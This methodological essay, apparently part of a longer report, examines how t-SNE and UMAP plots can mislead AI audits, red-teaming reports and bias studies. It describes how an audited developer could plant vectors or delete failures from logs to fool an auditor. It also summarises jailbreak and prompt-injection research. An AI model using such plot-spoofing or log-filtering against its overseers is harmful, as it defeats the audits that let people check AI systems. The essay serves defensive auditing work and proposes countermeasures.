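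Similar outliers can form their own cluster if there are enough of them. *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024) describes mixing 100 chest X-rays into a set of finger X-rays, where the chest X-rays formed a separate cluster. Each had many other chest X-rays as near neighbours. A failure that occurs 100 times in similar words could form a cluster in the same way. If the failure occurs only five times and the perplexity is 30, each instance has only four similar neighbours, so t-SNE must also link it to ordinary replies.

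Astronomers use t-SNE to look for groups of unusual objects. *J-PLUS* (2026) searched for unusual light spectra and compared the groups in the plot with existing catalogues. Some groups contained no known objects, so the astronomers inspected the spectra in those groups. An auditor can likewise read the replies in each small island, but this won't reveal the outliers that t-SNE has moved into large clusters.

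### Planted points

Bergam and colleagues also tested how easily someone could spoil a plot on purpose. They drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE showed as two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of all 400, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot still showed them. Tests with 1,000 and 5,000 points gave similar results.

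One point can do this because the middle of a high-dimensional cloud is nearly empty. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two points from the same cloud are typically about 63 units apart, but each is about 45 from the centre. The planted point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. At a perplexity of 30, it would take roughly half of each point's weight, and the rest would be spread much more evenly over both clouds than before. t-SNE then pulls all 400 dots towards the same neighbour.

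A lower perplexity makes the problem worse. At a perplexity of 1, the planted point gets all the weight. For this extreme case, Bergam and colleagues prove that one added point can make a dataset with two clusters and a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable to t-SNE from one whose points are all equally far apart.

They also tried this on text, with 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. An encoder called RoBERTa turned each article into 1,024 numbers. They made two kinds of extra points and measured the plot's silhouette score for the original articles only:

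- **Points between the topics.** Each was the average of two things: the centre of one of two broad clusters, and a random selection of ten articles. Adding 220 of them halved the silhouette score.
- **Far outliers.** These were random vectors scattered far beyond the articles. Adding 1,100 of them didn't weaken the clusters.

In the second test, a third of all the points were extreme outliers, and the plot still showed the news topics clearly. The points an auditor would most want to notice therefore had little visible effect, while the points that damaged the plot were unremarkable averages. PCA, by contrast, is vulnerable to far outliers, which dominated its plot in a test on artificial data.

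UMAP also hides far outliers, but it tends to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge. On the BBC articles, this made the UMAP clusters less clear. A single planted point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, although several could still change the shape of the clusters considerably. Bergam and colleagues describe their experiments with methods other than t-SNE as preliminary.

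### When the audited company supplies the data

An auditor of a closed model may depend on the developer for data. If the developer supplies embeddings rather than texts, it could add any vector, including one at the exact mean. A few planted vectors could merge separate clusters of men's and women's CVs into one cloud, so the plot would seem to support the developer's claim that its hiring model ignores gender.

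This is harder if the auditor computes the embeddings, because the developer would have to find real texts whose embeddings fall between the clusters. Texts that mix several topics might work, but Bergam and colleagues planted vectors rather than texts, so their experiments don't show how easy it would be to find such texts. The same thing could also happen by accident, for example if a dataset contains many generic replies that are slightly similar to texts in every cluster.

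An auditor can look for such points by counting how often each text appears among the ten nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always ten, but the single planted point in the Gaussian test would have a count of nearly 400. An older outlier detection method, ODIN, instead uses low counts to identify outliers. Schubert and Gertz note that some points in real data are naturally neighbours of many others, so a high count doesn't prove tampering. Many planted points could also share the effect, so that none has a conspicuous count. The auditor can remove the suspicious points, run t-SNE again and see whether the plot changes.

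A developer can mislead an auditor more simply by deleting the model's worst failures from the logs before sharing them. Neither t-SNE nor any other method could then find those failures in the logs. Developers may also remove failures without intending to deceive, since companies routinely delete duplicates, very short replies and conversations that a safety filter has flagged. The auditor would need to draw the sample from the unfiltered logs, or at least get a list of what the developer removed and why.

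### Sampling and overlapping dots

Sampling can also leave out rare cases before t-SNE runs. Suppose a chatbot fails badly once in 10,000 replies, and the auditor plots 5,000 replies chosen at random from a million. The chance that the plot contains no failures is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. The auditor would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The fraud experiment avoided this problem by including 50 frauds among its 5,050 transactions. A random sample of that size would have contained about nine, because 492 of the 284,807 transactions in the full dataset were fraudulent.

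Some people thin out the dots in a finished plot to keep it readable. *Evaluation of Sampling Methods for Scatterplots* (2020) compared seven ways of doing this in a user study. Random sampling was best at preserving how dense each region looked, but three other methods were better at keeping outliers. One of those three deliberately favours outliers, which makes outliers look more common than they are. None of the methods can reveal an outlier that t-SNE has already placed inside a cluster.

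In a plot with many points, dots can hide one another (overplotting). Xia and colleagues used plots of 600 by 550 pixels with solid dots 3 pixels in radius. Each dot covers about 28 pixels, so 50,000 dots would have more than four times the area of the plot. Their largest dataset had 1,083 points, which would cover at most about 9% of the plot, so the participants never faced this problem.

When dots overlap, what readers see depends on the order in which the software draws them. If it draws 50 red dots for harmful replies first and 49,950 grey ones on top, most of the red may disappear. If it draws the red dots last, they all stay visible and may make failures look more common than they are. Smaller or partly transparent dots reduce the overlap, but a single red dot under dozens of grey ones would still be hard to see. An auditor who already knows which replies are harmful can avoid the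 problem by listing them.

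## What have red-teaming reports concluded from maps of prompts and outputs?

Researchers have used maps of prompts and outputs to conclude that attacks fall into distinct themes, that some kinds of harmful output are more varied than others, that a detector has learned to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that a test set covers its subject well. The conclusions about themes and detection are fairly sound, mostly because the researchers also read the texts or measured the detector's accuracy. The conclusions about variety and coverage are weaker, and in one case the researchers' own counts are evidence against the conclusion.

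### Anthropic's hand-labelled map

The AI company Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to make its language models behave badly in conversation. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) plotted the resulting 38,961 attacks with UMAP. Each dot is one attack, and brighter dots are attacks that the worker rated more successful. The researchers annotated attacks by hand and marked several "thematically distinct clusters" with labeled ellipses. They don't specify in the caption which embeddings they plotted.

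The annotations partly support this claim that the groups are separate. Reading the attacks can show that those inside an ellipse share a theme, but attacks on the same theme may also lie elsewhere on the map. A stricter test would be to label a random sample of attacks without looking at the map and check whether each attack's nearest neighbours in the original space have the same label. Some thematic clustering was likely anyway, because workers had instructions to keep each attack to a single topic.

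The sizes of the clusters are weak evidence of which harms the models are most prone to. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, around 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Clusters with more texts take up more space, so a large one may only reflect the favourite subject of a few prolific workers. Colouring the dots by worker would have shown whether this happened.

Ganguli and colleagues write in a footnote that their attacks seem more diverse than those in an earlier dataset, but they add that they haven't quantified the difference and that it's partly due to having collected more data.

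### STAR and the problem with clustering a plot

Google DeepMind's STAR method gives human red-teamers computer-generated instructions specifying, for example, which safety rule to test and which group of people the test concerns. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) examined whether such specific instructions narrow the range of attacks. They compared STAR's dialogues with three other datasets: Anthropic's attacks, attacks from an event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. They sampled at most 4,000 dialogues from each to make the comparison fair.

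Weidinger and colleagues embedded the dialogues with an encoder called Gecko, then used UMAP to project the embeddings into two dimensions, based on each dialogue's five nearest neighbours by cosine distance. They grouped the dialogues into 20 clusters by applying a clustering algorithm to the two-dimensional coordinates. Two reviewers named the clusters independently, and a third helped settle the two names they disagreed on.

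The algorithm, Ward clustering, starts with every dot as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance between dots and their cluster centres. Merging clusters of size m and n whose centres are a distance d apart adds

mn / (m + n) × d²

Suppose clusters A, B and C have 100 texts each, and in the original space B is 1 unit from A while C is 2 units away on the other side. Merging A with B would add 50 × 1² = 50 to the within-cluster sum of squares, and merging A with C would add 50 × 2² = 200, so Ward's method would merge A with B. If UMAP draws C 2 units from A and B 6 units away, merging A with C on the plot still adds 200, but merging A with B adds 50 × 6² = 1,800. Ward's method then merges A with C, and reviewers have to find one name for two unrelated topics.

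UMAP can also split one group into two pieces, which Ward clustering will probably count as two themes. Readers may then take the named clusters and their counts as independent confirmation of the map, although the clusters and the map come from the same coordinates. In STAR, racism and sexual content each appear in the names of two clusters, and one cluster combines account passwords with stories. These could be real patterns in the dialogues or products of the layout, and clustering the Gecko embeddings directly would help to tell which.

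The advantage of clustering after projection is that UMAP can sharpen clusters that are blurred in hundreds of dimensions. But an analyst can get some of this benefit by reducing the embeddings to ten or twenty dimensions instead of two, which leaves more room to preserve the clusters' true arrangement.

Weidinger and colleagues fixed their settings in advance to avoid cherry-picking, but their descriptions of the resulting map differ. In the main text, they write that visual inspection shows "the coverage and low clustering" of STAR compared with the other red-teaming datasets, while in the map's caption they write that it shows "similar coverage and clustering".

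The table below uses the published cluster counts for a rough check. The effective number of clusters is calculated with the same formula as perplexity, so it would be 20 for a dataset spread evenly over all 20 clusters.

| Dataset | Share in its three largest clusters | Effective number of clusters | Clusters with under 1% of its dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56% | 9.8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 52% | 10.7 | 6 |
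| DEF CON | 43% | 12.7 | 4 |
| Flagged by users | 55% | 11.4 | 3 |

STAR is the most concentrated dataset by all three measures. Its instructions deliberately targeted subjects such as hate speech and stereotypes, and its largest clusters match those subjects, so the concentration isn't a failure. The small differences deserve little weight because the clusters come from the map. Still, the counts don't support the paper's claim of "low clustering" or its later statement that STAR gives more control over the target "without resulting in higher clustering".

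STAR has better evidence of coverage that doesn't use embeddings. Weidinger and colleagues counted the attacks targeting each combination of race and gender and found a fairly even spread, except for three groups for which they couldn't recruit enough participants.

The map is more useful for finding gaps. The reviewers named one cluster for advice and recommendations and another for image analysis and software. Together, these two clusters hold 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but only 1.3% of STAR's dialogues and less than 1% of each of the other two red-teaming datasets. Weidinger and colleagues warn that the embeddings may reflect differences in style between ordinary users and red-teamers, and note that their red-teamers couldn't upload documents. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to read the flagged conversations and write tests based on them.

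### Tight and dispersed harms in *HarmProfile*

*HarmProfile* contains more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 language models, sorted into 15 categories. An appendix shows their embeddings in a t-SNE plot coloured by category. The appendix describes hate, privacy violations and sexual content as tight, well-separated clusters, and fraud and illicit activity as more dispersed and partly overlapping. It says this dispersion would be expected if some harms allow more varied outputs.

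These claims are about how tight and how well separated the clusters are. t-SNE largely removes differences in spread, so the plot is weak evidence for the claims about tightness. Any real differences in tightness may also reflect how broadly the categories were defined. Fraud and illicit activity each have six subcategories, more than any other category, and those of fraud range from spam to market manipulation. Hate and privacy have three each.

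The hate category has 9,767 outputs, and more than 5,000 of them come from one model writing about a single subcategory. In that run, new topics almost stopped appearing after about 3,000 outputs, and later outputs mostly recombined existing themes. If the cluster really is tight, it may be because one model repeated itself.

The plot also has curves along its top and right edges showing each category's distribution along the two axes. In the appendix, these curves serve as evidence for the claim that categories differ in their spread and number of peaks. But the axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning, and rotating the plot doesn't change the loss. If a category consists of two islands side by side, the top curve has two peaks for that category, but it would have only one if the plot were rotated by 90 degrees.

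*HarmProfile* does measure spread in the original space elsewhere in the study. For each output, it calculates the average cosine distance to the 16 nearest outputs by the same model in the same category, using the jina-embeddings-v5-text-small encoder. It averages these distances and combines the result with two other measures into a single diversity score. The discussion of the t-SNE plot doesn't use this distance to compare the tight and dispersed categories, although that would be a much better test than looking at the plot.

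Even this test would be incomplete, because the measure only covers each text's 16 nearest neighbours. Suppose a category has two subtopics of 50 texts each, with a distance of 0.1 between texts on the same subtopic and 0.8 between texts on different ones. Every text's 16 nearest neighbours are in its own subtopic, so the measure is 0.1, the same as for a category with only one subtopic. The average distance over all pairs is about 0.45. Fraud could therefore score low on this measure and still be the broadest category.

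A researcher could test whether fraud outputs are more varied than hate outputs by drawing equal samples from each category, with the same number from each model, and comparing the average distance between all pairs within each category. Repeating this within single subcategories would show how much of the difference comes from the way the researchers defined the categories.

### Plots before and after training

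A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a detector for jailbreaks in 11 languages. They trained several models with and without translated examples and made t-SNE plots of hidden states from each. For three of the models trained with translations, they report greater separation between jailbreaks and benign prompts, which they take as a sign that the models learned features shared across languages. They also conclude that their own detector's plot shows better separation and tighter groups, and that this validates their method.

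The detection results are a more direct test. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of jailbreaks the detector catches, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Model | F1 without translations | F1 with translations | Separation in the plot, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 22.4% | 78.1% | Not mentioned |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.7% | 94.0% | Increased |
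| Qwen2.5 | 47.4% | 45.4% | Not mentioned |
| Qwen3 | 48.1% | 95.2% | Increased |
| DeBERTa | 63.5% | 96.8% | Increased |
| Jiang and colleagues' detector | 19.1% | 98.5% | Better |

The plots are mostly consistent with the scores. The models that the researchers list as having visibly better separation all score at least 94%, and the list doesn't include Qwen2.5, which didn't improve. Llama-2 is the exception, because its score more than tripled but the researchers don't comment on its plot. This would make sense if t-SNE shows whether most neighbours are of the same kind but tends to miss improvements that leave the groups partly mixed.

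The scores support the claim that the detector separates the two kinds of prompt, so the plots add little evidence for it. The plots don't show how far apart the groups have moved, because each is a separate t-SNE run with its own scale, and t-SNE can draw the same gap for very different distances. The discussion of the plots also leaves out the layer and the perplexity. To show that the groups moved apart, the researchers could have reported silhouette scores from the same layer before and after training.

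The plot provides less evidence than its number of dots suggests, because the 660 test items are only 60 prompts, each in 11 languages. If training makes a model represent the translations of a prompt almost identically, their 11 dots will cluster together, and finding all of them on the correct side of a gap is little more evidence than finding one there. The headline score of 98.5% is the best of five runs, which averaged 97.3%.

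When Jiang and colleagues trained four of the models without translations, the test prompts formed 11 clusters, one for each language. This is the most convincing pattern in these plots. Because t-SNE doesn't use the language labels, the match is strong evidence that language had a large effect on the distances between embeddings. The models may still have recognised jailbreaks within each language, which the detection scores can measure.

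### A disclaimer, and its limits

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against jailbreaks and uses t-SNE plots to help explain the design. Each of four plots shows vectors from the 12th layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct for several families of jailbreak and a different set of benign prompts. The jailbreaks appear in several regions, and some overlap with the benign prompts. Dang and colleagues treat this as a reason to explore defences that adapt to each prompt instead of relying on one fixed direction in the original space.

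Unlike most researchers who publish such plots, they describe theirs as "qualitative visualizations rather than quantitative evidence of separability in the original representation space." They also state which layer they used and how they averaged the vectors, and they use the same t-SNE settings in all four plots. This use is exploratory because they take an idea from the plots and then run experiments to test whether the resulting defence works.

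However, the disclaimer comes late in a paragraph that opens with the unqualified claim that jailbreak representations "remain spread across different regions and overlap with benign inputs." Someone who skims the paper will probably remember that claim and the picture, so a disclaimer works better in the caption.

Dang and colleagues also found that how well a measure separates harmful prompts from harmless ones can depend on which harmless prompts are used. They tested attention entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its attention over a text. They scored it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score approached 1 in many layers when the harmless prompts were school maths problems, but it was close to 0.5 in many layers, and sometimes lower, when they were ordinary instructions.

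These figures don't test the t-SNE plots, which show different vectors. But the same problem could easily arise in a plot. If an auditor compares requests for dangerous information with maths problems, a clear gap between the two groups may only show that the model represents maths differently from other text.

### Why a wider area doesn't mean better coverage

Covering a wide area of a t-SNE map is poor evidence that a test set is diverse. Suppose one auditor writes ten prompts and rewords each 100 times, while another writes 1,000 different prompts. Each set will fill the map when plotted separately, and the two will probably take up similar areas even when plotted together, because t-SNE spaces dots similarly whether or not the texts are near-copies.

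White space is just as hard to interpret. t-SNE and UMAP push clusters apart, so a gap between two clusters needn't correspond to a type of prompt the auditor forgot. If someone later adds a new kind of attack and reruns the projection, the existing dots may move too.

Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, measured diversity without a plot. They tested whether a system that generates red-teaming prompts produces more varied ones when it writes from the point of view of a particular person. They used three measures:

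- **Word diversity** is 1 minus the average overlap in words between prompts.
- **Seed distance** starts from the fact that the system makes each prompt by changing an existing one, called the seed. The researchers subtract the seed's embedding from that of each successful prompt and average the distances between the resulting vectors.
- **Nearest-failure distance** is calculated in the same way, but they subtract the embedding of the most similar unsuccessful prompt.

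The last two measures compare the changes rather than the prompts. If the system made the same change to every prompt, seed distance would be zero even if the prompts covered a hundred topics.

| Version of the system | Word diversity | Seed distance | Nearest-failure distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without personas | 0.592 | 1.697 | 0.923 |
| One fixed persona, a historian | 0.580 | 1.678 | 0.937 |
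| One fixed persona, a yoga instructor | 0.633 | 1.697 | 0.923 |
| New everyday personas generated as it runs | 0.670 | 1.762 | 0.980 |

Generating new personas gives the best result on every measure. The other comparisons depend on the measure. The yoga instructor persona increases word diversity but leaves both distances unchanged, and the historian persona lowers two measures and raises the third. An auditor who reports only one of these numbers could choose the most flattering one, as they could with plots. All three measure how varied the prompts are, but varied prompts can still miss the attacks that matter.

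Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, come closer to measuring coverage. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They count how many of the 34 techniques on a published list succeed at least once. Their system covers 31, while the best of three rival systems covers 22.

Coverage grows with the number of successes, so they also compared equal samples of 98 successes from each system. In these samples, the leading system averaged 22.9 techniques and its best rival 20.4, which reduced the lead from 9 techniques to 2.5. A red-teaming report that compares the coverage of two test sets of different sizes should make the same adjustment.

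Damianakis and Psounis also measured diversity in the original space, as a check that doesn't depend on the list. They first masked the goal of each attack so that differences in subject wouldn't count. They used the average cosine distance between pairs and the Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of different texts. The Vendi score is 1 if all the texts are identical and equals the number of texts if they have nothing in common.

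They also published a map of successful attacks and wrote that their system's cloud of dots "is the widest". Comparing widths on such a plot is usually risky, so they scaled each system's dots to make the average distance between them match the true average, which they print beside the system's name. Readers can compare the overall widths, but the scaling doesn't guarantee that any particular pair of dots is the right distance apart.

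The map, however, leaves out the test scenarios that a standard ready-made attack could already break. On the remaining scenarios, Damianakis and Psounis's system has the most diverse successes with both encoders they tried. Across all the scenarios, one rival matches it with one encoder and beats it with the other. The map accurately shows the spread of the attacks it includes, but the choice of attacks affects which system looks most diverse.

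A list of techniques also doesn't show which techniques are missing, and a test set can look complete when it isn't. In *HarmProfile*'s long run on one kind of hate, no new topics appeared after about 3,000 outputs. But when another model proposed 100 topics that hadn't appeared, the first model produced harmful outputs on all of them. An auditor could test coverage similarly by asking people who haven't seen the test set to write new attacks, then counting how many lie far from every existing prompt in the original embedding space.

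## What have bias audits concluded from embedding plots?

The most convincing bias study to include a t-SNE plot found that two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings left much of the bias in place. Its evidence comes from measurements in the original embedding space, not from the plot. Researchers who relied on t-SNE plots as evidence reached weaker conclusions. The audits that New York City requires don't use embeddings.

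### Gender in "debiased" word embeddings

A word embedding is a vector for a single word. In older models such as word2vec and GloVe, a word has the same vector in every sentence. Researchers often measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along the line from *she* to *he*:

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

Hard debiasing sets this component to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, so it changes *nurse* but not *queen*. Another method, GN-GloVe, trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then delete.

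Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, objected that a word's neighbors also reflect its gender associations. In a toy example where the first coordinate is gender, the embeddings are *nurse* (−0.4, 0.8), *receptionist* (−0.3, 0.7) and *captain* (0.4, 0.1). Hard debiasing sets the first coordinate to zero, which reduces the distance from *nurse* to *receptionist* from 0.14 to 0.10 and the distance from *nurse* to *captain* from 1.06 to 0.70. *Nurse* now has no bias by the formula, but it is still seven times closer to *receptionist* than to *captain*.

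To test this on real embeddings, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured in the embeddings before debiasing. They split these words into two clusters without using the gender labels. They used k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original bias and tested it on 4,000 others. They then counted how many of each word's neighbours were male-biased and correlated this count with the word's original bias.

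| Test | Before hard debiasing | After | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

They report running k-means on the word vectors and using t-SNE only to draw the accompanying figure. The percentages therefore describe the original space, unlike the cluster counts in STAR, which came from map coordinates.

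The figure shows that the two groups remain visible after debiasing. It is a poor guide to how much bias the methods removed, because each panel is a separate t-SNE run and the width of a gap means little. Clustering accuracy is a clearer measure. About 75 of the 1,000 words fell into the wrong cluster after hard debiasing, compared with one before. The classifier result is even stronger evidence, because it holds for words outside the classifier's training data.

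These numbers don't show what separates the groups. The male-biased words include *teammates*, *training_camp* and *knee_surgery*, and the female-biased ones include *bra*, *breastfeeding* and *diets*. K-means may partly be separating sport from clothing and the body, and would probably do so even in embeddings with no gender bias. Gonen and Goldberg would reply that such associations between words are how stereotypes survive debiasing. The correlation for professions is better evidence for their view, since it compares words of a similar kind. The clustering result also covers only the most strongly biased words, less than 4% of the vocabulary they used for hard debiasing.

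### Reading success off a plot of professions

Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, used t-SNE plots to argue the opposite, that a debiasing method had worked. Most of their paper concerns BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, but the plots show word2vec vectors of professions. Their best method masks common first names in the training text and trains the model to distinguish gendered words from neutral ones.

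They report that after this treatment, professions form small clusters by field with "well demarcated boundaries", *nurse* shifts to a different cluster, and *hairdresser* and *nanny* move further apart. These observations are based on distances and gaps in separate t-SNE runs, so they are weak evidence of any change in the embeddings. Measuring the distance between *hairdresser* and *nanny* in the original space before and after the treatment would have shown whether they moved apart.

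Yarrabelly and colleagues also repeated the k-means test with 91 professions that people had rated as stereotypically male or female. Averaged over 15 runs, the original vectors scored 58.0% and the debiased ones 51.6%. The researchers describe 50% as the unbiased score, but they match clusters to genders in whichever way gives the higher accuracy, so even random clusters would average about 54%. The original vectors had hardly any gender clustering to remove, perhaps because they were trained on a small dataset. The professions seem to regroup in the plots, but the measured change is small and starts from a score already near chance.

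The neighbours that Yarrabelly and colleagues list for *nanny* show a gender association that doesn't appear in the plot or the score. After debiasing, the share of its neighbours that counted as biased fell from 0.65 to zero. But of the 20 neighbours they then list, the five with the most gender bias by the formula were *bacall*, *farrow*, *gellar*, *roseanne* and *marge*, which appear to be the names of actresses and female characters. Yarrabelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method didn't remove every name.

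The BERT evaluation relied on other measures. One compares the probability the model gives a sentence with the stereotypical pronoun to the probability it gives the same sentence with the other pronoun. On one set of test sentences, the stereotype score fell from 60.6 to between 52.3 and 54.0, depending on the method. This is better evidence of debiasing than the profession plots, although it applies to a different model.

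### An "internal audit" without a projection

In an IBM study, *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*, Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026) compare embeddings without projecting them. They present their method as "an internal audit of model behaviour". They take the final-layer hidden states for a gender term and an occupation in the same text and calculate the cosine similarity between them. They then compare the similarities for male terms with those for female terms, before and after bias mitigation.

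They compare the two groups' scores using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, which is the largest difference between the groups in the share of scores below any given value. If 60% of the male scores and 34% of the female scores are below 0.5, and the gap is no larger at any other value, D is 0.26. D ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Model and texts | D before | D after |
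|---|---|---|
| BERT, applications for HR jobs | 0.260 | 0.129 |
| BERT, applications for plumbing jobs | 0.520 | 0.160 |
| BERT, invented sentences | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| Llama 2, male-stereotyped jobs, terms in the same sentence | 0.223 | 0.167 |
| Llama 2, female-stereotyped jobs, same sentence | 0.258 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2, male-stereotyped jobs, adjacent sentences | 0.092 | 0.078 |
| Llama 2, female-stereotyped jobs, adjacent sentences | 0.049 | 0.084 |

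The difference between genders shrank in six of the seven comparisons and grew in the other. This supports the claim that the mitigated models represent male and female terms more similarly, at least relative to these occupations. A t-SNE plot could not have supported this claim, because it is about distances, which t-SNE does not reliably preserve.

It's less clear that the shrinking differences mean the models stereotype less. D doesn't show which gender a job is closer to, and in the original BERT model *plumber* was closer to *female* than to *male*, contrary to the stereotype. In the original Llama 2, female terms were also closer to male-stereotyped jobs when the term and the job were in the same sentence. Either these models had an unexpected bias, or cosine similarity in the final layer measures something other than stereotyping.

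The significance tests also need careful interpretation. After mitigation, Nizhnichenkov and colleagues found a significant difference between genders for HR but not for plumbers, although D was larger for plumbers. This is probably because there were fewer plumber texts. If each gender had the same number of texts, the p-values imply about 50 per gender for plumbers and several hundred for HR. An auditor who reported only that the plumber difference had become "not significant" could lead readers to conclude that the model was fair, when the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

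The Llama 2 comparison is between the base model and its chat version, which had extensive further training, so the changes may have little to do with gender specifically. The BERT comparison isolates gender better because the mitigated version used training text with the genders swapped. Both BERT models also learned to shortlist job candidates. The study reports their accuracy, 97%, but not how often they shortlisted men and women, and it leaves the connection between embeddings and fairer behaviour to future work.

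### A t-SNE plot as a warning of high risk

ValidMind, which makes software for validating AI models, includes a t-SNE plot called *EmbeddingsVisualization2D* among its tests of text encoders. The test isn't specific to bias, but its documentation is unusually direct about how to read the plot. It lists two "Signs of High Risk". Embeddings "highly concentrated in a specific region of the plane" might mean that the model isn't learning diverse representations. Wide gaps could mean that it is "over-segmenting" the texts and may generalise poorly.

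The first sign fails to detect the fault it is meant to detect. Suppose a defective encoder gives all texts nearly the same vector, making every distance a hundredth of what it would be in a good encoder. Because t-SNE ignores the overall scale of the distances, it can produce exactly the same plot for both encoders. The average distance between embeddings would reveal the fault.

The second sign is ambiguous even when the gap is real. If a bank's encoder places complaints about credit cards far from complaints about mortgages, it may be doing what the bank wants. The width of a gap also depends on t-SNE's settings. Testing the encoder on new texts would show more directly whether it generalises.

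Small samples add another difficulty. If the user chooses a perplexity greater than the number of texts, the software lowers it to one less than the number of texts. With 25 texts and a perplexity of 30, it would use 24. Each text has only 24 possible neighbours, so the software can reach that perplexity only by giving them all equal weight. The affinities then contain practically no information about which texts are alike, and any cluster or gap in the plot reflects how the algorithm ran rather than what the model learned.

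ValidMind warns that the projection loses information, that repeated runs can differ, and that nobody should use the coordinates directly for further analysis. These warnings are sound, but a validator who follows its advice about high risk would still draw conclusions from the features that t-SNE distorts most.

### Race and ancestry in *All of Us*

Human genetics offers a precedent for what can happen when a plot of this kind appears to sort people into groups. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes the release of 245,388 genomes by All of Us, an American programme that aims to sequence a million. Its ancestry figure includes two UMAP plots made from PCA data, one coloured by self-described race and the other by ethnicity. A third panel shows each person's estimated mixture of six ancestries.

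Geneticists objected within days. *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024) quotes Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, who warned that many people would see such figures as evidence that race and ethnicity are closely aligned with genetics. Bick conceded that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis. *What it means to abandon race in science?* (Yudell and Hammonds, 2024) discusses criticism of the racial categories themselves, a problem that a different projection method would not solve.

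The statistical objection is that UMAP can make gradual variation look like separate clusters. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, tested this on a smaller public dataset containing African Americans, Puerto Ricans, Nigerians, Britons and Spaniards. UMAP put African Americans and Puerto Ricans in two separate clusters, with a few people from each group in the other's cluster. PCA separated the European and West African samples but spread the two American groups between them, with no clear division. Irizarry also ran UMAP on 100 random points from a single Gaussian distribution, and it split those into clusters too.

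PCA suits this question because it is linear. If a person's ancestry is half from one population and half from another, their genetic variants will on average be midway between the two, so PCA tends to draw them about halfway between the populations. UMAP places people according to their nearest neighbours, which doesn't necessarily put someone of mixed ancestry at the midpoint.

In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 230,016 unrelated participants with PCA and with software that estimates each person's ancestry proportions. They found that genetic variation followed gradients across racial and ethnic categories rather than forming discrete clusters. About 93.4% of the genetic variance was within these categories. Hispanic or Latino participants averaged 50% European, 31% Native American and 13% African ancestry,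 with standard deviations of 17 to 23 percentage points, and their ancestry covered nearly the whole range of possible mixtures of the three.

The labels are still related to genetics. Bick and colleagues report that ancestry predicted from the genome agreed with self-reported ethnicity for 87.7% of participants. A label can be fairly predictable even when the underlying variation is continuous, because many small differences add up. A bias audit could encounter the same situation with dialect. If people mix features of two dialects to varying degrees, a classifier may guess their group fairly well, but a UMAP plot with two separate clusters would wrongly suggest that nobody mixes them.

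Geneticists still use UMAP. *Topological stratification of continuous genetic variation in large biobanks* uses it to prepare data for clustering, usually in three to five dimensions, because the extra dimensions preserve neighbourhoods better. The paper also includes PCA versions of its plots and warns that people at opposite ends of a cluster may differ greatly. These precautions would make a plot in a bias audit less likely to mislead.

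Other researchers could do the reanalysis because they had access to the All of Us data. It still took 11 months to appear as a preprint, and Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry* reported its journal publication in June 2025, 16 months after the original figure. Most outside readers of an AI audit won't have the embeddings they would need to reanalyze its plots.

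### Association tests

Many studies of bias in embeddings report a number from an association test instead of a plot. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It compares two sets of target words, such as science and art, with two sets of attribute words, such as male and female names. For each target word w, the test calculates how much more similar it is to the first attribute set, A, than to the second, B:

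s(w) = average cosine similarity to A − average cosine similarity to B

The effect size for target sets X and Y is then

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over both sets

A permutation test shuffles the target words between X and Y many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. Gonen and Goldberg used this test to check whether names still had stereotyped associations after debiasing. Their three tests, on career and family, maths and arts, and science and arts, were all significant at the 5% level for both debiasing methods. They didn't report effect sizes, so their results show that associations remained but don't measure how strong they were.

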